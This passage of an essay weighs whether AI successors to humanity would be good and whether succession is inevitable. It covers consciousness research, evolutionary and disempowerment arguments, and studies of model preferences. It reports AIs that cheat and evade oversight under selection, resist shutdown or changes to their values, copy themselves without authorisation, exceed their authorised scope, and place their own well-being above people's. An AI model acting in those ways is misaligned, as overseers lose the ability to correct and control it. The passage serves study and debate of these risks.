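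Alexander also does not expect people to supply the missing qualities by merging with machines. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander thinks any similar period for AI in general will end before the technology for merging exists.

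Alexander's last condition concerns how the successors replace us. He imagines a fleet of more advanced aliens on its way to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens presumably have hopes and dreams, yet he bets that even Larry Page would want us to fight back. Alexander appeals to the basic rights of life, liberty and property, and says that aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think. Shiller's proposal would meet this condition because humanity dwindles by choice, but a takeover by force would not, however happy the machines were afterwards.

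Some of the conditions seem more important than others. A single vast mind that loved music and treated us fairly would fail the condition about individuals, but its future would not obviously be bad. A million separate minds that felt nothing would be a much greater loss.

### Would other humans pass?

Carlsmith worries about the consequences of applying the same standards to people. The economist Robin Hanson has pointed out that future humans may also have values very different from ours, and Carlsmith thinks the fragility argument makes this problem worse. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best possible experience for ever, or with spending their lives in a machine that simulates happiness. If those values would ruin the future, Yudkowsky would have to class these friends with paperclip maximisers.

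He borrows an analogy from Alexander to show how this can happen between people who agree about nearly everything. Several of San Francisco's train lines share track for several stops, so it doesn't matter which train you take. Then the lines split, and one train ends up in Richmond and another in Warm Springs. Similarly, people with different moral theories agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But with unlimited power, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with bliss, while one who cares only about preventing suffering might prefer it empty.

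The usual reply is that humans share bodies, brains and upbringings, and would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Many people also want things mainly for themselves and their families, and two perfect egoists could share all their opinions and still each want the money for themselves. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that I should trust nobody else with the future, or even myself next year, because I might read a book or fall in love and come out with slightly different values.

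Carlsmith does not believe this conclusion, and he thinks plenty of humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. He suspects the trouble comes from asking what a mind would do as dictator of the universe. We have never had to trust our neighbours that much, because laws, rivals and elections stop any of them from gaining that much power. He would rather think about the balance of power, in which those with good values need enough power to protect themselves but need not rule. On Daniel Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, he likewise described a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AI as a tool.

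A commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that if every powerful stranger with different values made us worse off, we should regret ordinary population growth. But few people would prefer a world of 800 million humans to one of 8 billion just to have a larger share of the power. This is a good reason not to fear difference in itself, though it is less reassuring about AI. An AI, unlike a new human, might be able to outthink everyone else combined, and Carlsmith concedes that AI might upset the balance of power he relies on. Even a balance among AIs would not be much of an improvement if they valued only trivial things such as staples or drawing pins.

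Carlsmith's worry shows that the fragility argument needs a limit, though it does not refute Yudkowsky, who could reply that some humans would indeed make terrible dictators. If small differences in values would ruin the future, the argument rules out our great-grandchildren as well as machines. Otherwise, some machines may be acceptable successors too.

### Whether anyone is there

Consciousness needs to be treated separately from traits such as kindness and curiosity. We can learn something about those traits by watching what a mind does, but behaviour might not reveal whether it is conscious, as with the patient in Moravec's operation.

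The consciousness condition applies to whoever lives in the future, not necessarily to whoever runs it. An unconscious AI that looked after a galaxy of happy people would not be a tragedy. Consciousness is also not enough, since conscious successors might be miserable. Christiano therefore thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than its own experiences. He doubts that many good lives will come about by accident if nobody is aiming for them.

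In a 2023 survey, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a way to investigate whether an AI is conscious. They list the features a conscious system would have under each of several scientific theories, then look for those features in the AI. The more of them it has, the stronger a candidate it is for consciousness. The method avoids asking the AI whether it is conscious, because the answer would be of little use if the AI had learned from human writing how conscious beings talk. But the method assumes that the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness, and it can be no more reliable than the theories it draws on.

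One of these, global workspace theory, holds that the brain contains many specialised processors that work without our awareness, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They began with patterns of activity that the model could put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured how much a small change in the model's internal activity raised or lowered the chance that it would produce that word, immediately or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. Averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to put into words, rather than what it happens to produce next. They called these patterns the J-space. When they suppressed it, the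 model could still write fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), in an *External commentary* that Anthropic invited, describe how the researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it was reading a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and gave the franc as the currency before the euro, but it kept writing in Spanish. The swap had changed what the model could report and reason about, but not its automatic skills.

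Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark. On their view, being conscious of something is just having it enter the workspace, so a machine could in principle be conscious. They still urge caution because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its own past, and it largely lacks the loops of activity that sustain a conscious thought in the brain. In humans, stimuli enter awareness suddenly. Later tests found a similar all-or-nothing switch in the model but did not show that its limits match ours. Gurnee and colleagues add that the model has no clearly separate processors and that information passes through it in only one direction.

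Anthropic was studying its own product, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the findings on another model. What the findings mean is less certain. Philosophers distinguish having information available for speech and reasoning from having any experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the first brings the second. Someone who accepts Dehaene and Naccache's theory should now take the possibility of a conscious machine more seriously, but the findings provide very little evidence for someone who thinks that feeling requires a living body. They also don't show whether Claude enjoys anything, or whether a quite different machine built in 2050 would.

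### Whether to wait

If it matters this much whether successors would be conscious and good, and nobody knows yet, even someone who would love to see good successors has a reason to wait. Suppose keeping humanity is worth 1, and replacing it has an even chance of being worth 10, if the successors are conscious and good, or 0, if they are not.

| Choice | Successors conscious and good | Successors not | Average |
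|---|---|---|---|
| Replace humanity now | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Keep humanity for good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Find out, then choose | 10 | 1 | 5.5, less the cost of delay |

Waiting raises the average by half a point because it saves humanity in the cases where the successors would have been worthless. A century's delay in a billion-year future loses one part in ten million, which lowers the average by only about 0.0000005 points. On these figures, we could wait for 100 million years before the loss from delay outweighed the gain.

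The example assumes that the choice stays open while we wait. If there were a chance *r* that humanity would destroy itself first and leave nothing, waiting would be worth 5.5 × (1 − *r*), which falls below 5 once *r* exceeds one in eleven, or roughly one in a thousand each year over a century. A rival might also launch successors in the meantime. If the rival's rushed successors had only a one-in-five chance of being good, they would be worth 2, and waiting would still be better as long as the chance of being overtaken was below one in seven. People who believe a race is already under way may think that chance is higher, but they would then have a reason to slow the race as well as to join it.

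It also assumes that waiting settles the question. Suppose a century of research produced a test that gave the right answer with probability *a*, whether or not the successors were good. Acting on the result would be worth 5*a* + 0.5, so the test would have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to beat replacing humanity at once. The threshold is this high because the example makes good successors worth ten times as much as we are, so wrongly rejecting them loses a lot of value. With a less accurate test, ignoring the result and replacing humanity anyway has the higher expected value. Most people would refuse to stake humanity on a coin toss, however good the possible outcome. To justify that refusal, they would have to reject either the figure of 10 or the practice of averaging over outcomes that include the end of everyone.

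## Is succession inevitable? The evolutionary arguments

Waiting for better successors makes sense only if people still have a choice. Samuel Butler doubted that they did in his 1863 newspaper letter "Darwin among the Machines", which described machines as a new kingdom of life. He wrote that watches had descended from bulky old clocks, and that clocks might go extinct if everyone came to prefer watches. Machines could not breed, but people did it for them by building more of the useful ones and improving each model.

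Butler thought this would eventually put machines in charge. He expected them to treat us kindly, because they would need us as we need our horses and dogs. Even so, he called for people to destroy every machine immediately. He wrote that if readers thought this was impossible, it proved that their servitude had already begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a nation destroys its recent machines, but only after a civil war that kills half the population.

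Butler was partly joking, but people do become dependent on machines in this way. A town that replaces its wells with electric pumps gets cleaner water and soon can't do without electricity. No one has to decide to become dependent, because each improvement is worth having. But we can depend on something without being ruled by it, as we depend on wheat. For Butler to be right, the machines we depend on must also have aims and be able to act on them. An AI might meet that condition, although no Victorian steam engine could.

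### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton has a shorter argument that succession is inevitable. He gave it to Patel, who accepted all of it:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
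4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The premise about research is probably true, though the research may take a long time. Sutton himself thinks today's language models are a dead end, because they imitate what people say and have no goals in the outside world. Still, nothing we know about brains suggests they do something no machine could. Building an intelligent machine may not require a full understanding of intelligence, since intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it.

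Progress is also unlikely to stop at human level by itself. AlphaGo beat every human player at the board game Go, and Patel pointed out that its successor, AlphaZero, would beat AlphaGo every time. Research would probably continue past human level unless people coordinated to stop it.

The claim that intelligence brings power is much less certain. Heads of government are rarely the cleverest people in their countries, and the physicists who designed nuclear weapons did not get to decide whether to use them. Among humans, power also comes from money, office, popularity and force.

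Comparing species gives Sutton better support. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, reports that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the weight of all mammals. The survival of gorillas now depends on us. The gap between a superintelligence and us might be more like the gap between us and gorillas than the gap between a professor and a president. But we design AI systems, train them to be obedient and keep them in buildings with a power switch, and gorillas never had that kind of control over humans.

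Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A highly intelligent mind would gain power if power served its goals and nobody stopped it. But if its goal were to carry out its owner's instructions, its intelligence would make the owner powerful. That would not be succession, though it could be terrible for everyone else.

Even if all four premises are true, we can't infer from them who the successors will be. Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to augmented humans, which allows for both replacement and transformation. His conclusion also allows for coexistence, because the most powerful minds could leave everyone else alive.

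### Could people agree to stop?

Sutton is right that nobody speaks for humanity, but succession is inevitable only if coordination is impossible, not merely absent. People can also agree on one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little during the Cold War, yet both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

A defender of Sutton could reply that an agreement not to build superintelligence would have to last for ever. If it had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. At that rate, succession would eventually happen. But suppose the chance of collapse were 20 per cent in the first century and then halved every century, as inspectors improved and people got used to the rule. The agreement would then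 have about a 65 per cent chance of never collapsing. So the argument depends on whether such an agreement would become easier or harder to keep over time, and cheaper computers would make it harder.

Some AI companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

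That month Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. The US government also announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

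There was at least as much evidence on the other side. In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Anthropic was still speeding up when METR reviewed its work in November.

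OpenAI's pauses were responses to its own accidents. They show that a company can stop for a while, even at some disadvantage to itself, but not that anyone can make a competitor stop. Together, the events of 2026 suggest that coordination is weak, but they are far from showing that it is impossible.

### Natural selection among AIs

If competition continues, it may also change what AIs are like. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs will evolve by natural selection and that the most successful will be selfish. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

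- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** different variants spread at different rates.

These conditions don't require genes or even living things. Web browsers meet them because their features differ, each version resembles the last, and people use some browsers more than others. Internet Explorer died out even though Microsoft prevented users from removing it. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

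AIs can meet the conditions for natural selection too. Companies and armies will want different agents for different jobs. Developers modify existing models, or reuse the data and methods that worked before. Successful AIs get more users, and competitors copy them.

None of this makes AIs dangerous by itself, since web browsers also evolve. But Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

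He imagines one company telling its AI not to break the law and a less responsible company telling its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better and others will adopt it. An AI that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, and an AI that only appears useful may spread just as well as one that is.

Hendrycks points out that the central equation for how traits evolve, the Price equation, contains no biology. In the simplest case, where every copy exactly resembles its original, it is:

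change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI agents cheat when they can get away with it, and people make 110 copies of a cheat for every 100 of an honest agent. Cheats make up 52.4 per cent of the population after one generation and 99 per cent after fifty. Fifty human generations take more than a thousand years, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AIs could eventually pass in minutes.

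Animals sometimes help each other, mostly when they are related or can expect a favour in return. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect us, because AIs will not be related to us, and AIs that surpass us in everything would gain little from our help. He accepts that varied groups often make better decisions, but compares including humans in a group of such AIs to putting toddlers on a jury.

Hendrycks wrote the paper as a warning, although its title sounds like a prophecy. He says that unprecedented economic and global coordination could stop the competition that selection depends on. He also suggests designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, inspecting their inner workings and building institutions that encourage cooperation. One would be an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state, in which cooperative AIs would together restrain selfish ones.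 He does not think careful training would be enough, because no training objective can select against all deception.

### The case of the domestic dog

Whether cheats spread depends on who decides which AIs get copied. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks moves from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes selection by breeders, to conclusions that hold only when nobody is choosing. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as lions do, but breeders made them obedient by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from breeding. If developers found and deleted a fifth of all cheating AIs before anyone could copy them, a cheat would leave only 88 copies for every 100 that an honest agent leaves, and cheating would die out.

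Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and they think AI is still thoroughly domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Engineers foresee some of the effects of a change, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes start again from scratch, while species evolve mostly through small accidental changes. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could breed AIs to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

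Hendrycks's best reply is that competition limits which AIs developers can breed. If cheating AIs make more money, a company that deletes them may lose to one that keeps them. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made technology safer. Airlines compete by persuading passengers that they take safety seriously. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although critics expected competition to make reactors more dangerous.

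These examples work because the people who pay for a dangerous product are among those it hurts, or because governments regulate it strictly. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, but a firm whose AI misleads people other than its customers may profit from it, much as factories profited from dumping waste in rivers. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI would be harder to regulate than aeroplanes or reactors, because people use it for so many things and engineers understand it less well. Their historical examples show that competition need not make AI more selfish, but they are weak evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

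An AI might also work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich say that an AI with such a plan must already be selfish, so the plan can't explain how it became selfish. But AIs might acquire selfish aims another way. Many AI safety researchers expect instrumental convergence, in which an AI with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gain resources because both help it reach that goal. Boudry and Friederich don't address this argument. Boudry later wrote, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. If the argument holds, domestication would be much harder than his comparison with dogs suggests.

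### Could AI go feral?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they escaped and reproduced without human control, as domestic animals do when they go feral. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that technology was moving in this direction. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* gives their distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. One ecosystem already exists in a computer world called Tierra, where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites, as Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

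Müller and his co-authors reject the comparison between AIs and farm animals. Breeders selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can control a cow. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which is the main reason humans can control other animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the researchers expect selection for intelligence to make AIs better at deceiving people and escaping.

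Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, for a reason he and Friederich give in their paper. A chess program has no information about what it is or how people trained it, but companies will have strong incentives to build AIs that do.

Imperfect control can make matters worse by selecting for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a new kind of cheat hides so well that developers delete only one in twenty. It would then leave 104.5 copies for every 100 that an honest agent leaves. Even if only one agent in a million were this kind of cheat at first, such cheats would outnumber the honest agents in just over 300 generations. Boudry and Friederich would point out that developers would have to miss the problem, or fail to respond to it, for all that time.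 Boudry argues that, so far, companies that find deceptive behaviour have retrained their models to remove it.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) says that breeders of complex AIs will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that such testing can easily miss rare catastrophes. Statistics support the second claim. If an AI passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would fail about 300,000 times in a billion tasks.

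Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies, but acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve. Natural selection also requires the copies to differ in ways that they pass on. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to natural selection because it uses a language model to rewrite agents and keeps the promising versions. But as Boudry points out, humans chose the coding tests used to select which versions have offspring.

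Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral one day, and that destroying them all would be very hard. He doesn't expect them to destroy us, because computer viruses have fought antivirus software for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He admits that humans are an exception, having hunted several large animals to extinction, but says feral AIs would have to face loyal ones. Humans were also the most intelligent species involved, so their case is the one most like succession. Much of his reassurance therefore depends on domesticated AIs staying loyal and keeping up with the feral ones.

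Both Boudry and his critics want to prevent AIs from reproducing on their own. Müller and his co-authors want central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls on regulators to measure how close a system is to evolving by itself, which would help them decide when such control should begin. But no country could enforce central control alone, so it would need the kind of global agreement that Sutton says we lack.

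### Humans and AI as one organism

In evolution, separate organisms sometimes merge instead of one displacing the other. Microbes that had lived separately merged to form the complex cells from which all plants and animals descend. Biologists call such an event a major transition in individuality, because things that once reproduced separately now reproduce as parts of a whole. The biologist Paul Rainey discussed whether people and AI might go through such a transition in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. He distinguishes this from a change in how we store and pass on information. Printing changed how we do that, but people and books don't reproduce as a unit.

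Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers three ways in which AI could alter human evolution:

- Powerful AIs that do not reproduce could organise human society, and so change which people or groups do well. Rainey thinks present language models broadly fit this description, but it would not make humans and AI a single individual.
- AIs that do reproduce could form partnerships with humans, as the merging microbes did with each other.
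- Children could inherit AI as part of their upbringing, until the human and the AI formed a lineage together.

Under the last of these, a family's AI might help raise a child, go with her when she left home, and help raise her own children. If families with better AIs had more descendants, selection would act on the family and its AI together. This would be a kind of transformation, although nobody would need to get an implant or upload their mind.

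Something that begins inside an organism can also come to harm it. Rainey gives the example of contagious cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils. These cancers began as an animal's own cells and are now separate lineages that live at their hosts' expense.

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg raised the possibility of a merger in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists growing human dependence on AI among the early signs, and says the outcome depends on how societies govern it. Hochberg told heise online, in *Research*, that such a change would be neither unusual "nor necessarily threatening". He gave insect societies as an example of the stable organisation that can result, but they are not very comforting, since most worker ants never reproduce and have no say in how the colony lives.

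A true merger would also take a long time. Natural selection on human families takes many generations, while companies replace their AI models every few months. For the foreseeable future, decisions by companies and governments will change the relationship between humans and AI much more than the number of children people have will.

### Losing power without a fight

People could also lose power to AIs that never cheat, escape or reproduce. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to care what people want.

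If a government loses the support of its people today, its officials might refuse to work, its soldiers might refuse to shoot, and a general strike would cut off its money. If AIs ran the offices, the army and most of the economy, the government could function without the people's cooperation. Some oil states are a mild example, because rulers who live off oil revenue need less from their citizens and often give them less say.

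Kulveit and his co-authors expect losses in one part of society to cause losses in others. People who earn less have less money to spend on influencing politics. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has a reason to make rules that suit them. Culture could also drift if AIs produced most of what people read and watched and became most people's closest companions. At each step, anyone who refused to use AI would fall behind.

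This argument avoids several weaknesses in Sutton's and Hendrycks's. It doesn't assume that intelligent things seek power or that AIs are selfish. Domesticating AIs would not prevent the outcome it describes, because even perfectly obedient AIs could make most people unnecessary to whoever gave the orders. The argument is close to Butler's, but he worried about our dependence on machines, while Kulveit's group worries that anyone would have little need for us.

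People whose work isn't needed can still have power. Retired people vote, own property and often benefit from government policy. But they live in countries where younger people work and the government still depends on the public. If nearly everyone were retired, people would have to rely on law and ownership alone to keep their power. These protections might last if people secured them early, for example by giving every citizen a share in the AI economy that no later government could easily take away. Kulveit and his colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI, and strengthening democratic institutions. All of this would be much easier while governments still needed human workers and soldiers.

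### What wins and what is good

None of these arguments shows that succession is certain, but together they give good reason to expect it if competition continues unchecked. Succession would not be good just because it was likely. Hendrycks criticises Page, Sutton and the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber for apparently treating the direction of evolution as progress. Schmidhuber has written that humans will not remain the crown of creation, and that this is fine because we are a tiny part of a grander scheme leading the universe towards greater complexity.

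In evolutionary theory, the fittest individuals are just the ones that leave the most copies. Evolution gave us parental love, but also an appetite for sugar that makes us ill and a tendency to mistrust strangers. We judge these traits by what they do to people, not by whether they once helped our ancestors have children.

Hendrycks adds that unchecked selection could be bad for AIs as well. Animals have evolved claws, shells and poisons in arms races that waste resources and often leave neither side better off. AIs could end up in a similar permanent conflict, and would suffer from it if they can suffer. Successionists would also lose little by slowing down, at worst a few colonised galaxies a year by Hendrycks's estimate. A successionist who cares about the successors should therefore want people to interfere with their evolution.

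## Would human values survive in machine successors?

People who want to steer the evolution of AI need to know what AI systems value now and how competition would affect those values over many generations. Researchers have begun to measure the values of present systems. The long-term effects of competition are harder to study, and most of the debate about them relies on simple models of growth and on how human values have changed so far.

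### The optimistic case

AI safety researchers used to worry that nobody could write down human values completely enough for a machine to follow. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard example in which an AI told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat, something its owners had never thought to forbid.

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, seem to avoid the problem. They learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and it is hard to predict what people will write about their cats without learning how people feel about cats. Developers then train the models further on people's judgements of their answers. Many researchers came to believe that, with enough data, models could pick up shared norms in this way. An optimist would add that successors built from such models would start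 out much closer to us than a paperclip maximiser, because they would have been trained on our letters, novels and arguments.

However, knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A good con man understands what his victims hold dear. Human writing also records much cruelty and bigotry, and models learn about those too. The optimist therefore needs evidence about what models choose.

### Asking models what they prefer

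Mazeika and colleagues made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question with the options in both orders, to allow for models that tend to pick whichever comes first.

Researchers checked whether the models' choices went round in circles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no ranking of the three drinks. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

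The researchers then gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², because a model may not answer the same way every time. On this method, the probability that a model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function. If the average scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if they differ by the combined spread in the denominator, it is 84 per cent. The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also resembled each other more, probably because companies train them on much of the same text.

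The most disturbing results concerned the value that OpenAI's GPT-4o placed on different lives. Its answers treated one Japanese life as worth roughly ten American lives. They also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, lives in China above lives in the United States, and the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues say that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

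The ten-to-one figure needs careful interpretation. The researchers assumed that the score for *N* lives follows the curve *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *b* reflects how much the model favours the country and *a* how much it cares about numbers. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is:

exp((difference in *b*) / *a*)

A model with the same bias between countries that gave half as much weight to the number of people affected would have an exchange rate of a hundred to one. Part of GPT-4o's apparent disregard for Americans may therefore be insensitivity to the size of a disaster, which is also common in humans. But the preference for some countries over others would remain, and probably no one at OpenAI chose it.

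Larger models were more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI power by force, which is reassuring. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed. This would protect a successor's good values from later drift, but it would also help a successor keep bad ones. For now, developers can change these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, even on questions outside its training.

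### From answers to behaviour

A model's answers could be consistent and still depend on how the question is asked. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make over 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates between them shifted by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn ten to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one. So the direction of a strong bias might well stay the same across contexts while its exact size means little.

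The researchers also asked models which of two countries had, for example, cooler people or better vibes. Earlier work had found that models favour rich countries. In this study, each of the five models leaned more towards rich countries than its own average when the question had no context, and less when it was writing a video script. Researchers who ask only questions without context will therefore tend to overestimate this bias.

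Some measurements are more stable. *EconEvals* (2025) tested how patient six models were with money and varied the names of the people in the question. The choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the scores, and changing the names had no significant effect. The two studies are compatible, because changing a name is a much smaller change than giving the model a different job. Models have stable tendencies, but some depend on the task.

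An AI that wanted to serve human values would also have to work out what people want, and it could fail despite good intentions if it misjudged their preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested how well language models judge preferences about flights, flats and hotels. Six models read a person's description of what they wanted and estimated how much that person would value the options, but the models' estimates were persistently inconsistent across question types.

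A model's stated preferences may also have no effect on its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven newer models had consistent preferences. Rankings fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

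The models did not do better work for outcomes they preferred. The judges chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do well, the judges chose that version 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were capable of better work.

This is good evidence that models don't work towards their stated preferences as an ambitious person would, but weaker evidence that they have no values. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, even though she cares more about the first. The models did worse when the prize was something harmful than when there was no sponsor, which suggests that some outcomes do affect their work. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this result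 may reflect only that training.

A model's answers to questions can show which values it is able to express and roughly how it ranks them in a given setting, but not what it would do with real power when nobody could correct it. No experiment on present models can fully settle that, because none of them has such power.

### Whose values do models reflect?

The phrase "human values" is misleading if it suggests that humans agree. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, five American and five Chinese, with people born and living in the United States. It used 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Each option expressed one of the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security, tradition, power, pleasure and benevolence. Schwartz proposed that people in nearly all cultures recognise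 the same basic values but rank them differently. Of the 55 human participants, 47 passed the attention checks.

Huang and colleagues measured similarity by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of priorities follow the same pattern and −1 when they are opposite. The models' average priorities correlated at 0.99 with the people's. Any two models also correlated at 0.99 or higher, whichever country they came from, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

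This supports the optimist's claim that models absorb human priorities, but the 0.99 figure may be weaker evidence than it seems. Two AI models wrote all the options. If the benevolent option was usually the most sensible advice, people and models would both tend to choose it, whatever else they valued. Because the participants were all American, the study also cannot show whether models are closer to Americans than to Nigerians or Japanese.

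The lack of variety among models is more worrying for anyone who hopes they will carry on human values. If everyone had the average person's priorities, there would be no monks, no gamblers and hardly any revolutionaries. The true gap in variety between people and models is probably smaller than measured, because each person answered only about 107 questions. When the researchers repeated a question with the options in a different order, people gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time, so some of the differences between people must be noise. But people's priorities also varied widely on a standard questionnaire, unlike the models'.

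The values that models and people claimed on the questionnaire only loosely matched the values behind their choices, with a correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Since people show this gap too, it doesn't prove that a machine's values are fake unless it also proves that ours are.

### A preference for machine writing

Even models that share our general priorities could treat us unfairly. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested in *AI–AI bias* whether models favour things that an AI has described. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had models write alternatives. A model then had to recommend one item from each pair without being told who had written the descriptions. Sometimes the same model had written the AI version. Thirteen human research assistants also made choices, about six for each kind of item.

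| Item | Model that wrote the AI description | Models chose it | Humans chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
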